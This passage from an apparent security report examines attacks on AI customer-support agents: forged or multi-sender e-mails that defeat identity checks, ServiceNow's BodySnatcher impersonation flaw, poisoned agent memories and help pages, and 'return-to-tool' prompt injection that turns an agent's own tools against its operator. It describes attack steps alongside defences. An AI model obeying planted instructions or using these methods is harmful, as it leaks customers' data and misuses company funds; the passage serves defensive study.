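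Microsoft has since extended Defender's checks to tools connected through Agent 365, its system for managing companies' agents. The checks now cover what a tool returns as well as what the agent asks it to do, according to Trent's *Runtime Protection for Agents*. For the kitchen shop, this could catch a malicious checkout note before the model reads it. But the check would have to recognise the attack from its wording, the same difficulty faced by the filter that blocked Zenity's e-mails.

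## Agents that take an e-mail address or phone number as proof of identity

The travel agent's software would first have had to identify who was in the chat to keep Tenable's researchers out of other customers' reservations. Before a support system acts on a request, it needs authentication to establish who is asking and authorisation to decide whether that person may have the request carried out. Without authentication, a stranger could pose as the kitchen shop's customer with the broken kettle. The shop also needs authorisation, because otherwise that customer could prove who they are and still read a stranger's order.

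On a website, the customer signs in once, and the browser then sends a session token, a long random code, with every request. The shop's software uses the token to find the account and returns only that account's orders. After that, the software doesn't rely on a typed e-mail address to identify the customer, so entering someone else's address doesn't bring up that person's orders.

E-mail has no session. Suppose the customer writes to the shop's support mailbox instead:

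1. The shop's mail server receives the message and checks whether it really comes from the domain it names.
2. The server passes the message to the agent as text, including the sender's address.
3. The agent writes a lookup call containing that address.
4. The account system finds the address and returns the orders. It runs the lookup under the agent's service account.
5. The agent writes an answer, and the mail software sends it to whichever address the message gives for replies.

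The mail server has the result of the check in step 1, but the account system decides in step 4 using only the address. It therefore can't distinguish a verified address from one copied from a forged message. The shop can send one customer's orders to someone else even when each system works as designed.

### Tests on live support agents

Inti De Ceukelaire looked for this gap in companies' live support agents. In a few weekends he earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. He presented the work at the security conference DEF CON 34, and *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes it for the bounty platform Intigriti. The payments show that companies accepted at least some of the findings as real flaws. The write-up doesn't report how many agents he tested or how many resisted, so it can't show how common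 the flaws are.

The simplest attacks used a forged sender address, since anyone can put any address on an e-mail's From line. One chatbot let customers continue a chat by e-mail and identified them by the From line. De Ceukelaire e-mailed it using a victim's address and got it to send the victim a phishing message from the company's real support address.

Other agents could read billing statements or edit profiles. If an attacker forged a customer's request for a statement, the agent would normally reply only to the real customer. But some agents also replied to everyone copied on the request, including the attacker.

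### One address checked, another looked up

Mail servers can detect much forged mail with three linked standards. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain and checks the envelope address, which servers use for delivery and readers rarely see. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that names a domain. DMARC then compares the domain that passed either check with the domain on the visible From line. Only SPF validates the envelope address, although Ayoub and De Ceukelaire write that DKIM does too. Without DMARC, neither check verifies the From line that a support agent reads.

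De Ceukelaire got past sender checks with a message that named more than one sender. The mail check tested one of the attacker's addresses and passed. The agent then looked up the account under the victim's address, and the reply went to the address in a third field, also the attacker's.

The fault can be written as a broken equation. Let *v* be the address that the mail system verified, *a* the address that the agent looked up, and *r* the address that received the reply. The exchange is safe only if

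owner(*v*) = owner(*a*) = owner(*r*)

Here the attacker owned *v* and *r*, and the victim owned *a*. No single program compared all three.

Mail systems had this weakness years before companies connected agents to them. *Composition Kills* (Chen, Paxson and Jiang, 2020) showed that mail servers and mail programs interpret some messages differently, and that attackers can use the differences to impersonate senders. Dark Reading's *Email security features fail to prevent phishable from addresses* gives the example of a server that verifies one From line while the reader's program displays another. The attacker then still has to deceive a person, who might find the request odd, whereas an agent that reads the wrong line can access a customer's account and send out its contents within seconds.

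The IETF, which sets internet standards, published a new version of DMARC on 20 May 2026 (*IETF publishes updated DMARC specification*, 2026). According to the specification, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), validation normally stops without a verdict when a message names more than one domain on the From line, although the receiving server may choose to continue. Software that blocks only mail marked "fail" would let a message with no verdict through.

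A failed check doesn't keep a message out of the mailbox either. Forwarding and mailing lists can make legitimate mail fail, so Herr and Levine advise servers not to reject a message solely because the owner of the sender's domain has asked for failing mail to be rejected. They recommend that the server attach the results of its checks to the message. A support system can then read those results if someone programs it to.

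To prevent this, the shop's own software should process the addresses before the model sees the message. It should refuse any message with more than one sender, require an explicit DMARC pass, use the sender's address to find the account, and send the answer only to the address already on file. Dartmouth College applies the last rule in its chat system, where the e-mail tool can write only to the person who is logged in, according to Dartmouth's *Email Tool*. Under that rule, someone who forges a request for a billing statement doesn't receive it, and the real customer gets an e-mail they didn't ask for. The rule does less against a forged request to cancel an order, because the attacker doesn't need to see the reply.

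Even a DMARC pass may not be enough for a support agent to identify a customer, because it confirms the domain but not the part of the address before the @ sign, as Herr and Levine point out. When a customer writes from a large mail provider, the shop relies on that provider to stop one user from writing as another.

A customer's mailbox can also send a request that the customer never made. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe how an attacker can use a victim's out-of-office reply to send an instruction to a support agent. The victim's own mail server sends and signs the reply, so it passes every sender check. The software should discard automatic replies before the agent reads them, and ask the customer to sign in and confirm before any payment or account change.

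### One address, two readings

In another test, De Ceukelaire proved his own identity and still received someone else's profile. The standard for e-mail addresses permits comments inside an address, and mail servers ignore them. He added a comment to his address, and mail still reached his mailbox, so he could pass the identity check. The agent then put the whole address, comment included, into a web request to the account system, which parsed part of the comment as a second address and returned that address's profile.

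Ayoub and De Ceukelaire note that neither program was technically wrong, since each followed its own rules for reading the string. As with SQL injection, programmers can fix this completely by encoding the address so that the account system treats every character as part of a single value.

It is safer still to stop using the address after the identity check, so that a second program cannot misread it. The shop's software can find the account number once and attach it to every later tool call, without letting the model write or change it. This also protects order 4472, provided the lookup tool returns only orders from that account.

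### Codes without a working limit

One agent sent a code to the customer's e-mail address before it would change the phone number on an account, and it blocked anyone who entered too many wrong codes. Such codes are secure only if guesses are limited. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so someone who gets three guesses has a three-in-a-million chance of finding the right one.

De Ceukelaire got three more guesses at the same code by adding a comment to the e-mail address. The system apparently counted guesses separately for each spelling of the address, even though several spellings led to the same account. An attacker who could repeat this without limit would have a 50% chance of guessing the code after 500,000 guesses.

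Ayoub and De Ceukelaire write that the trick is futile if the system issues a new code for each attempt. That is too optimistic. Each guess at a new random code still has a chance of one in a million, so the chance of at least one success in *n* guesses is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>*n*</sup>

The attacker's chance of success reaches one half at about 693,000 guesses, only 39 percent more than before. The owner would probably notice hundreds of thousands of e-mails, and codes that expire quickly make a slow attack on a single code harder. A four-digit code is much weaker, because even if it changed every time, an attacker would need only about 7,000 guesses for a one-half chance of success.

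NIST, the US standards agency, has a better rule in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which apply to government systems but can be adopted by any company. The chapter on passwords and codes, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, requires systems to count failed attempts against the account, so the spelling of an address makes no difference. It allows at most 100 failures in a row and forbids systems to reset the count when they issue a new code. With a six-digit code, 100 guesses give an attacker a one in 10,000 chance of success. A shop could set a lower limit, but an attacker could then more easily lock a customer out by entering wrong codes on purpose.

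NIST also prohibits the use of e-mailed codes for logging in, though systems may use them to confirm an address or recover an account. It treats a change of phone number as the registration of a new means of authentication, because later codes may go to the new number. A support agent that treats such a change as routine account maintenance asks for too little proof.

The code also has to go to an address that the company knew before the conversation began, as the Instagram takeovers showed.

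### Phone lines that trust caller ID

When a chat agent limits guesses properly, an attacker can try the company's phone line. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe three ways in which automated phone menus identify callers:

- **The caller's number.** The system compares it with the number on the account. Callers can fake the number that the system sees.
- **Personal details.** The system asks for something like a booking reference, a billing postcode or the last four digits of a US Social Security number. De Ceukelaire took over one account by trying out those four digits.
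- **A code sent by e-mail.** The caller reads it back. If the code stays the same and each new call brings new guesses, the caller can keep trying.

Four digits have only 10,000 combinations and, unlike a code, the company can't replace them after a failed call. If each call allowed three tries, an attacker would need about 1,700 calls on average to guess them. The phone system therefore has to count failures against the account across all calls. Chat and e-mail should share that count, or an attacker who ran out of guesses in one channel could continue in another.

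A phone system can use caller ID to find the likely account, but it should require separate proof before it reveals or changes anything. One option is to call back the number on file, because a person who fakes a number doesn't normally receive calls to it. NIST rules out voice recognition and accepts codes sent by phone only as a "restricted" method. Organisations that send such codes must offer an alternative, and they should look for warning signs such as a recently replaced SIM card.

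### Borrowed conversations and approvals

Support systems sometimes also treat knowing a case's e-mail address as proof that the sender belongs in the conversation. Many give each case its own address and add messages sent there to the case. If the addresses contain consecutive numbers, a stranger can guess them and put instructions into other customers' cases. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an attacker who targets a hundred possible cases with one e-mail. The system should check the sender as before, then accept the message only if the sender is already taking part in the case. Random case numbers make the addresses harder to guess, but people forward e-mails, so the addresses don't stay secret.

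An agent can mistake the source of an approval in the same way. In one example, a customer's e-mail includes a fake quotation of an earlier message in which the company agreed to a $4,200 refund. The support software displays the quotation as a message from staff, so the agent treats the refund as approved. To prevent this, the company can record approvals in a field that only signed-in employees can set, and have the refund tool check that field. A human approver's consent can't replace these checks, because the approver may see something different from what the agent reads.

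### ServiceNow: a shared secret and an e-mail address

Some support agents serve a company's own employees, and they often have more power than agents that answer customers. Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle employees' requests for equipment and technical help. In October 2025 Aaron Costello of AppOmni found that an outsider could pose as any user by supplying that person's e-mail address. AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, published in January 2026, calls the flaw BodySnatcher.

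The flaw began in Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot, which follows fixed scripts. Companies can connect it to services such as Slack, so employees can ask for help without logging in to ServiceNow. To protect the connection, ServiceNow requires the outside service to present a secret, which works like a password for the program, and then matches the person writing to a ServiceNow account.

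When ServiceNow added connections for AI agents, it protected them with two weak checks. The first was a secret that was the same in every customer's installation, so anyone who learned it from one installation could use it wherever the connections were active. The second required only an e-mail address, and ServiceNow then treated everything in the conversation as coming from the account with that address. Single sign-on and multi-factor authentication didn't help, because the attacker never went through the login page.

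A different secret for each customer would have made the attack harder, but it wouldn't have fixed the second check. The secret identifies only the connecting program, not the person using it, so anyone who stole one could still have claimed to be any employee.

AppOmni considered the impersonation a relatively minor risk by itself. An attacker could write to a human support worker in an administrator's name and ask for a new account, but the worker's reply would go to a preset address whose mail the attacker couldn't read. This made the deception harder to keep up.

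The AI agents made this flaw far more serious. Costello found an internal Virtual Agent script that could start any active agent the impersonated user was allowed to run, even one the company had never made available in a chat. ServiceNow also supplied an example agent that could create records in any table. In the demonstration, the attacker posed as an administrator and had this agent create a new user with administrator rights. The attacker then set a password through the ordinary forgotten-password page and logged in.

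ServiceNow had set the example agent's tool to ask for confirmation before each change, but the request went to the conversation the attacker had started. The attacker couldn't see the request but could approve it by waiting a few seconds and sending a general go-ahead. An approval step protects a company from an impostor only if the request reaches the real account owner, or another employee, through a channel the impostor doesn't control.

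The authorisation rules may have worked correctly throughout. An administrator is allowed to create users and assign roles, and ServiceNow had already accepted the attacker as an administrator.

ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October 2025, a week after AppOmni reported it, by replacing the shared credentials and removing the example agent. The company updated most of the installations it hosts, according to TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, while customers who run the software themselves had to install the update. ServiceNow described the flaw publicly on 12 January 2026 in the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Knowles (2026) reported AppOmni's findings three days later in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*.

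ServiceNow's entry classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". That describes an example agent that could write to any table, but not the missing identity check. The missing check matters more, because even if that agent had been removed, an outsider could still have posed as any employee and used the remaining agents. AppOmni likewise argues that requiring a second factor during account linking would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage.

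Customers can make the same mistake in connections they build themselves. AppOmni advises them to require a second factor, and warns that the script that links the accounts must also carry out the check, because changing the setting alone isn't enough. It also recommends switching off unused agents, since Costello's attack could start an agent that nobody had deployed.

AppOmni called BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date", based on what an attacker could have done. ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. Attackers later used a different flaw to enter some customers' ServiceNow installations, which led ServiceNow to release a security update on 5 June 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *ServiceNow Releases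 Security Update After Vulnerability Used to Access Customer Instances* (2026).

### Which faults belong to the language model?

One way to separate the old faults from the new ones is to imagine replacing the language model with a fixed menu that offers the same operations and uses the same accounts but can't interpret free text.

| Attack | Would it work against a fixed menu? |
|---|---|
| Forged or mismatched sender addresses | Yes, the menu would open the same wrong account |
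| Address that two programs read differently | Yes, if the software built the request in the same way |
| Repeated guesses at a code | Yes |
| False caller ID | Yes, and automated phone menus had this problem without language models |
| Instruction carried by an out-of-office reply | Probably not, unless the menu accepted commands by e-mail |
| Approval quoted in a customer's own message | No, if the menu read approvals only from a staff field |
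| Posing as a ServiceNow user | Yes |
| Creating a ServiceNow administrator | Only if the menu offered that operation |

Most of these are authentication faults that programmers already know how to fix. Making the model immune to prompt injection would do little to prevent them, as with Meta's recovery tool.

The agent can still make an old fault, the weak identity check, more damaging. A fixed menu offers only the operations its designers chose, but ServiceNow's example agent accepted a goal in plain English and worked out which records to create. An attacker who gets past the identity check can therefore ask for things the designers never considered. Limiting the agent to a few specific operations would reduce the damage but would not improve the identity check.

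AppOmni's earlier attack on ServiceNow, which CyberScoop covered in the same article as BodySnatcher, exploited a different kind of fault. In that test, a malicious ticket redirected an administrator's agents. The fix for BodySnatcher wouldn't have stopped it, because the administrator was genuine and had logged in properly.

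## Planted memories and poisoned help pages

An attacker can plant text in the agent's memory or knowledge base, and the agent may act on it days later while talking to an unrelated customer. Identity checks don't help because that customer is honest and has logged in properly.

### How an agent remembers and looks things up

A language model keeps nothing between conversations, so the software around it has to save whatever the agent should remember. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, an October 2025 post from the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains how Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, does this:

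1. When a conversation ends or times out, the software sends the transcript to a model, which summarises the user's goals and the agent's actions.
2. The software stores the summary, usually separately for each user, for up to 365 days.
3. When the user comes back, the software adds the summary to the agent's standing instructions.

The transcript includes the results of tool calls, so a web page the agent read on Monday can influence the summary. The last step then moves that text from a tool result, which has the lowest priority in a hierarchy like OpenAI's, into the standing instructions, which have the highest.

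Other agents keep many short memories and load only the ones that resemble the current request. The software typically turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and picks the few memories closest to the request. A knowledge base usually works the same way. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, downloads the company's help pages, and other software splits them into short passages and later retrieves those closest to a customer's question.

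Similarity search matches text by what it is about, regardless of who wrote it. If all customers share one store, the search can return one customer's sentence about refunds alongside the company's own rules when another customer asks about refunds.

### The Bedrock memory test

Unit 42 built a travel assistant on Bedrock that could book, look up and cancel trips, and read web pages. Each user had a separate memory. The attacker put hidden instructions on a web page and persuaded a user to give the assistant the link.

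The instructions targeted the model that writes the summary, so the assistant behaved normally during that conversation. Afterwards the summary contained the attacker's instructions under an invented heading. When the user booked another trip several days later, the assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server by requesting a web address that contained them.

Keeping each user's memory separate stopped the attack from spreading to other users, but it couldn't protect this user because the text had entered through the user's own conversation.

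This was one demonstration, with default prompts and without Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter. Unit 42 gives no success rate and does not call the problem a flaw in Bedrock. Amazon replied that customers can easily prevent such attacks by turning Guardrails on. Unit 42 agreed about this particular attack but doesn't report repeating the test with the filter on. A list of permitted websites would be a stronger defense, because it would have kept the assistant from reading the attacker's page and from contacting the attacker's server.

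### False records in a shared memory

The attacker in the Bedrock test needed a victim who would pass on a link. MINJA, the attack described in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), has no such requirement. It works on agents whose users share one memory, and the attacker is just another user asking questions.

These agents save each question with the reasoning that answered it, and retrieve the three to five most similar records as examples for the next question. The attacker asks about one patient and adds a false claim that the patient's data is now under another patient's number. The agent uses the claim in its reasoning and saves the record. The attacker then shortens the claim over several rounds, until the saved question looks ordinary and only the reasoning is wrong. When someone else asks about the first patient, the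 agent retrieves these records, copies their reasoning and looks up the wrong patient.

Dong and colleagues tested a health-records agent, a shopping agent and a general question-answering agent, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions planted a false record, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim produced the attacker's result. The shopping agent, the closest of the three to customer support, gave customers a different product from the one they asked for in 98.9% of the GPT-4o tests. It saved only the requests it had carried out to the user's satisfaction, but this doesn't keep out false records when the user is the attacker.

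### Does a full memory protect the agent?

The shopping and question-answering agents started with empty memories and the health-records agent with four records. A company's agent would have far more.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the health-records attack with six correct records already in memory (*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, 2026). The success rate fell from 62% to about 7% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 53% to zero with a small Llama model. They concluded that the attack would be very hard against a real system with millions of records.

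That conclusion is too reassuring. Dong and colleagues also varied the number of ordinary questions mixed in with the attack, from 25 to 100. The success rate dropped from 69% to 31% on one set of health records, but only from 96% to 89% on another, and for the shopping agent it barely changed.

The two studies probably disagree because their legitimate records covered different subjects. In the MINJA tests, the ordinary questions never mentioned the victim. In the retest, two of the six records were correct answers about the patient under attack, so the agent was likely to retrieve those instead of the false ones. The retest also covered only one pair of patients and used two attack questions per attempt, compared with fifteen in the original. With four attack questions and ten retrieved records instead of three, the success rates rose again, to 38% and 27%.

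The attacker chooses the subject, so the total number of records matters less than whether there are correct ones on that subject. A shop's agent will have plenty of records about late parcels but may have none about refunds for a product that went on sale last week.

A later paper, *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026), also tested agents that already had stored memories. It gave AI office assistants five simulated days of e-mails and meetings, then sent them poisoned e-mails and calendar invitations. Across five memory designs and four mostly small models, the agents saved about 98% of the planted texts and later acted on about 60%. Each assistant served one person, so these figures don't measure how often planted text spreads from one customer to another.

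Many of the planted texts were polite false statements, such as a claim that a colleague had a new e-mail address. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to look for prompt injections, it caught 85% of the texts written as commands but only 6% of those written as facts. This is a problem for support agents because a false refund rule can be written as a fact, without any command.

Planted text doesn't lose its effect over time either. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested personal assistants over five sessions after the attack. GPT-5.4 saved the attacker's text in only 3 of 36 memory tests, but in those three it acted on the text in every later session. Qwen3, an open-weight model, saved the text in 24 tests and acted on it in 14 to 17 of those in each later session. The researchers also told three of the models that they could inspect their memories and delete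 anything suspicious, but none of them deleted anything.

A company that tests its agent one conversation at a time could miss these attacks. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that models with low attack success rates within a single request were still vulnerable when a later, harmless request triggered the attack.

### Help pages written by strangers

A knowledge base serves every customer, so an attacker who plants text in one can reach other customers even if the agent has no shared memory. In their work on support agents' identity checks, Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a comment on a company's forum that mentioned a nonexistent discount code. The company's crawler indexed the forum together with the official help pages, and when a customer asked about discounts, the agent offered the code and cited the comment as its source. To an employee watching the conversation, the cited comment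 looked like any other internal document.

In another case, the crawler collected the researchers' user profile as trusted company content. The profile contained instructions that took effect whenever a customer typed a certain phrase. Someone testing the agent with ordinary questions would never have seen them.

Both crawlers treated everything on the company's domain as the company's own writing. The write-up doesn't report how the companies fixed this, but it seems fairly clear that they should index only a list of pages that only staff can edit. The drawback is that forums often have the only answer to an unusual problem. A shop could keep forum posts in a separate index and have its software mark them as customers' comments. This is fine for advice on descaling a kettle, but not for anything involving money.

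### An instruction that waits for the next e-mail

Some support agents watch a mailbox that also receives automatic messages, including login codes for the company's accounts with other services. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an attacker who forges a message from one of these services that tells the agent what to do with the next message from the same sender. The agent keeps the instruction, and the attacker requests a genuine password reset for the company's account. When the code arrives, the agent leaks it through a domain-name lookup, as in SalesBleed, and the attacker can then log in as the company.

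A filter that checks each e-mail separately would find little suspicious, because the forged message is short and bland and the other one is real. According to the write-up, the method should work on any agent with similar access, but the company in the example is invented, so it is unclear whether the attack has worked on a live agent. A strict sender check would reject the forged message. Sending login codes to a mailbox that the agent can't read would be even simpler and cost almost nothing.

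### A refund rule saved on Monday

Suppose the kitchen shop lets its agent save notes about each customer and general lessons to use with all of them. The shop's actual rule is to refund broken goods up to $100 within 30 days.

1. On Monday, a customer asks about a cracked bowl and mentions that the shop now gives refunds for 90 days. The customer doesn't ask for money, so there is no refund call for anyone to question.
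2. After the chat, the model that writes memories saves a lesson: the refund period is 90 days. It leaves out who said so.
3. On Friday, a different customer asks for a refund on an $85 pan that broke 70 days after purchase. The software retrieves both the help page and the lesson.
4. The agent takes the lesson to be a more recent rule and pays the $85.

Friday's customer did nothing wrong. The refund is below $100, so a cap on the amount doesn't stop it. An employee who reads Friday's log sees an agent applying a stored rule and might well assume a colleague had changed the policy.

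The shop needs a record of origin for each memory:

| Field | Entry for the false rule |
|---|---|
| Text | The refund period is 90 days |
| Saved | Monday, after a chat |
| Source | A customer's message |
| Approved by | Nobody |
| Used in | Friday's $85 refund |

The source reveals the error, because customers don't set refund policy. The shop can use the last field to find every other refund based on the same memory.

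The omission in step 2 is common. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, took customer-service dialogues from airlines, shops and phone companies and inserted the same claim twice, once from the user and once from a source with no right to decide the matter. In 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory-writing method, at least some of the saved memories lost that distinction. On average, this happened to only 17.8% of the unauthorised claims, mainly because the models did not save most of them.

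Models given memories without a source acted on 50.3% of the unauthorised claims and 49.4% of the authorised ones, so they could not tell the two apart. Naming the source in the memory's wording lowered the rate for unauthorised claims only to 40.5%. A separate label stating what the memory may authorise lowered it to 5.8%, and the label and wording together lowered it to 2.7%.

The shop's software should fill in the record of origin, because if the model did it, an attacker could get it to write that a manager had approved the rule. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system. Ordinary code checks a memory's recorded source before any payment or account change, and a memory from outside can't authorise either one. In the paper's tests, no unauthorised high-risk action got past the check, provided the records were correct. The system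 lets the user lift the restriction by confirming, but a shop would have to ask an employee instead, since most customers would confirm their own refund.

### What the remedies cost

**Separate memory for each customer** would have kept Monday's rule out of Friday's conversation. It also prevents accidents without an attacker. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the logins of 99 simulated users into one shared memory. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the agent received somebody else's login. Agents rarely used it, but when the user's own login was missing and a note presented another person's login as the user's, seven models used it in 80 to 94% of runs. Writing the owner's name into each note cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1, though a wrong name brought much of it back. Only splitting the memory kept other people's logins out of the context entirely.

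The Bedrock test showed that separation doesn't protect a customer whose own conversation brings in the attacker's text. Dong and colleagues add that an attacker who takes over or impersonates an account can still write to that account's memory, so separation works only as well as the identity check.

The drawback is that the agent can't use what it learns from one customer to help another. If fifty people report that the same kettle lid cracks, an employee has to notice and update the help page. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a compromise in which agents share reusable experience but keep personal preferences separate. That would not have helped the shop, because a lesson about refund periods counts as reusable experience and would be shared.

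**Source labels** work well only if code enforces them. In *After the Attacker Leaves*, marking stored text as untrusted rarely changed what agents did once they had saved the attacker's instructions. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, enforced the labels by keeping them on everything an agent stored and blocking actions that relied on untrusted data. Attack success fell to 0.2%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 62.5% to 35.3%, because many of them depend on outside information, such as the amount on an invoice.

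Zhan and colleagues report no such loss. Their automatic labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero, while task success stayed at about 40%. But in their honest tasks, the user had always stated the necessary fact, so the labels had nothing legitimate to block. Zhan and colleagues also count anything the user says as authorised. That suits a personal assistant, but in the shop it would give Monday's false rule the highest label.

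**Expiry** limits how long a planted memory can do harm. A three-day limit would have removed the rule before Friday, but an attacker could have got around it by planting the rule on Thursday. Short limits also mean that customers have to explain their problem again. Expiry may also fail unnoticed when an agent builds new summaries from old ones. Bedrock's default instructions give the summarising model its previous summaries, so the model could copy a planted sentence into a new summary with a new date. For a knowledge base, deleting old passages doesn't help while the forum comment is still online, because the crawler will collect it again.

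How well **review before saving** works depends on who or what does the reviewing. Torres and colleagues had a model score each candidate memory against a checklist, and added a second check when memories were retrieved. Together these cut attack success to below 12% on average for three of the four models and to 20% for the other, with little loss of usefulness. The attackers in the test didn't know about the defence and didn't try to get around it.

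Other automatic reviewers have done much worse. Sunil and colleagues tested a filter that scored memories for trustworthiness. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates, including the good ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82, of which 54 were poisoned, and gave every one of them a perfect score. Dong and colleagues found that a detector written for the health-records attack caught that attack about 97% of the time but caught none of the attacks on the other two agents. A general detector caught more of the attacks on those two agents, but on one set of health records it also flagged 34 of 50 honest questions.

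Human review is practical if the agent saves little to memory. An employee can't read a summary of every chat, but could easily approve a handful of shared lessons a week. Saving less also helps limit poisoning even without review. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories freely makes agents better at long tasks but easier to poison.

The kitchen shop has little reason to keep refund rules in its agent's memory. It can keep them on a page that only staff can edit, and have the refund tool compare the order date with the 30-day limit. The $85 payment then fails regardless of what is in the agent's memory. Somebody has to program each rule, and the check covers only the agent's actions, so the agent could still promise Friday's customer a refund that the tool then blocks.

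## What security tools see when a trusted agent is misused

Friday's $85 refund gave the kitchen shop's security products nothing to flag, because the agent had permission to pay it. Most attacks on support agents appear as normal activity in a company's existing security tools, because the agent logs in with its own account, uses the tools its operator gave it, and sends the same kinds of queries and messages as on any other day.

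### One ticket and seven controls

Suppose an attacker files a ticket about a late parcel and adds instructions for the shop's agent. That evening the agent takes up the ticket, looks up 200 strangers' orders under its service account, and lists the buyers' names and addresses in its reply, where the attacker reads them. The shop has seven common protections:

| Control | What it was built to catch | What happens here |
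|---|---|---|
| Web application firewall | Web requests that resemble known attacks, such as a database command typed into a search box | The ticket is ordinary English and passes |
| Network segmentation and sandbox | An intruder moving from one machine or program to another | The agent connects only to the database it always uses |
| Role-based access rules | An account acting outside its role | The role includes reading orders, so the database allows all 200 lookups |
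| Malware detection on servers | New programs, new files, unusual requests to the operating system | No new program runs |
| Data-loss filter | Sensitive data leaving in messages or files | It may flag a reply with 200 addresses |
| Text filter on prompts and replies | Wording typical of prompt injection | It may flag the ticket |
| Audit log | Nothing by itself; it keeps a record for investigators | It fills with permitted lookups by the right account |

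The firewall fails partly because of timing. It checks the ticket when the attacker submits it, and at that moment the ticket is harmless text. The agent reads it hours later from the shop's own database, and the firewall doesn't inspect that traffic.

The network rules did not stop this attack because the agent sent the list in a reply on the ticket, which needs no new connection. If the attacker had told the agent to send the list to an outside server instead, a ban on unknown outgoing connections could have blocked it.

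The data-loss filter has a real chance of catching the leak if the shop has installed it on ticket replies and not only on e-mail. The shop could hold back any reply with more than five postal addresses, but not every reply with one, because customers ask where their parcels are going. An attacker who guesses this can file 200 tickets that each ask for a single address.

Text filters are the only tool of the seven that vendors designed to counter prompt injection, and they sometimes work. When Unit 42 attacked a group of cooperating agents on Amazon Bedrock, turning on Amazon's built-in filter stopped the attacks.

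A filter also needs to let harmless tool results through. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured how often such filters flag them, including in τ-bench, a customer-service simulation. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the harmless τ-bench results and Horizon-Labs' filter flagged 0.7%, but ProtectAI v2 flagged 66.9%. A typical false alarm was a message confirming a password. The refund for the broken kettle involved three tool results, so at ProtectAI v2's rate, about 96% of such refunds would set off at least one false alarm if the errors are independent.

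ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of ordinary e-mails, so a buyer who tested it on such text would have seen no sign of a problem. A low false-alarm rate also doesn't prove that a filter catches attacks, because a filter that never flags anything raises no false alarms.

### Return-to-tool

Park of TrendAI uses the term "return-to-tool" for an indirect prompt injection that gets an agent to use its approved tools against the people it works for. The name alludes to return-oriented programming, an older software attack. Once operating systems began to block code that attackers brought with them, attackers strung together legitimate fragments of code already in the victim's program, in an order they chose. In Park's comparison, the agent's tools are the fragments and the injected text supplies the order.

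This explains most of the table. The firewall, the sandbox and the malware detector look for something an attacker introduces, such as a malformed request or a new program, so they have nothing to detect when an attacker supplies only text and relies on the victim's own tools. Park adds that the audit log shows routine operations, so "conventional monitoring has nothing unusual to flag".

Each line in the shop's log looks ordinary on its own, but 200 lookups for one late parcel are unusual, and anyone who counted them would notice. However, the database's log doesn't link the lookups to the ticket, so an employee might think it was just a busy evening.

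The comparison with return-oriented programming is also imperfect, because in that technique the attacker controls exactly which code fragments run. An agent's model selects the actions itself and may refuse or make the wrong tool call, so an attacker often has to try several times.

Park's definition of return-to-tool covers only indirect injection, so it excludes the free trip that Tenable's researchers got by typing their requests straight into the chat. A firewall or malware detector would miss both kinds of attack for the same reasons. "Confused deputy" covers both and is the more useful term for deciding what to fix.

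### Where ordinary access rules would have worked

Park's argument is weakest on access rules. Park writes that these control the tables an agent can touch but "not the rows within those tables". That is true only of table permissions, and Postgres, the database in two of TrendAI's three tests, also has row-level security.

TrendAI later conceded most of this in its advice on defences. Ordinary database rules could have stopped the main damage in all three tests, with row-level security protecting the passports and narrower logins restricting the two ticket agents.

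Row-level security takes more work with an agent than with a website. The agent uses one login for everybody, so the shop's software has to set the current customer's identity in the database before the model makes any calls. If the model writes its own database queries, it may be able to change that setting, and an attacker can ask it to. The shop's agent has only a fixed lookup tool, so it couldn't change the setting, and the attacker's ticket would get 200 empty results.

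Park's argument is stronger for work that needs wide access, such as answering a sales manager's question about all leads, because row-level access rules can't distinguish a legitimate read from theft. These rules also don't check the content of a permitted change, so they can ensure that the agent edits the right customer's address but not that the new address is correct.

Companies that concentrate on prompt injection can also overlook simpler faults. Praetorian examined an internal assistant whose filters scanned every prompt for attacks, and found a critical flaw in a misconfigured parameter between the application and its AI backend. Rehme, Piontek and Marx began a review of a large organisation's public assistant by finding its backend's address in the web page's code. They argue that the most severe flaws in such assistants often have nothing to do with manipulating the model. Meta's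 failure to compare addresses fits that description, though neither report gives figures on how common such flaws are.

### A retailer's shopping assistant

A case from July 2026 mixes both kinds of fault. The security company Rein Security tested the shopping assistant of a major retailer, which it didn't name for legal reasons. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* gives the stages:

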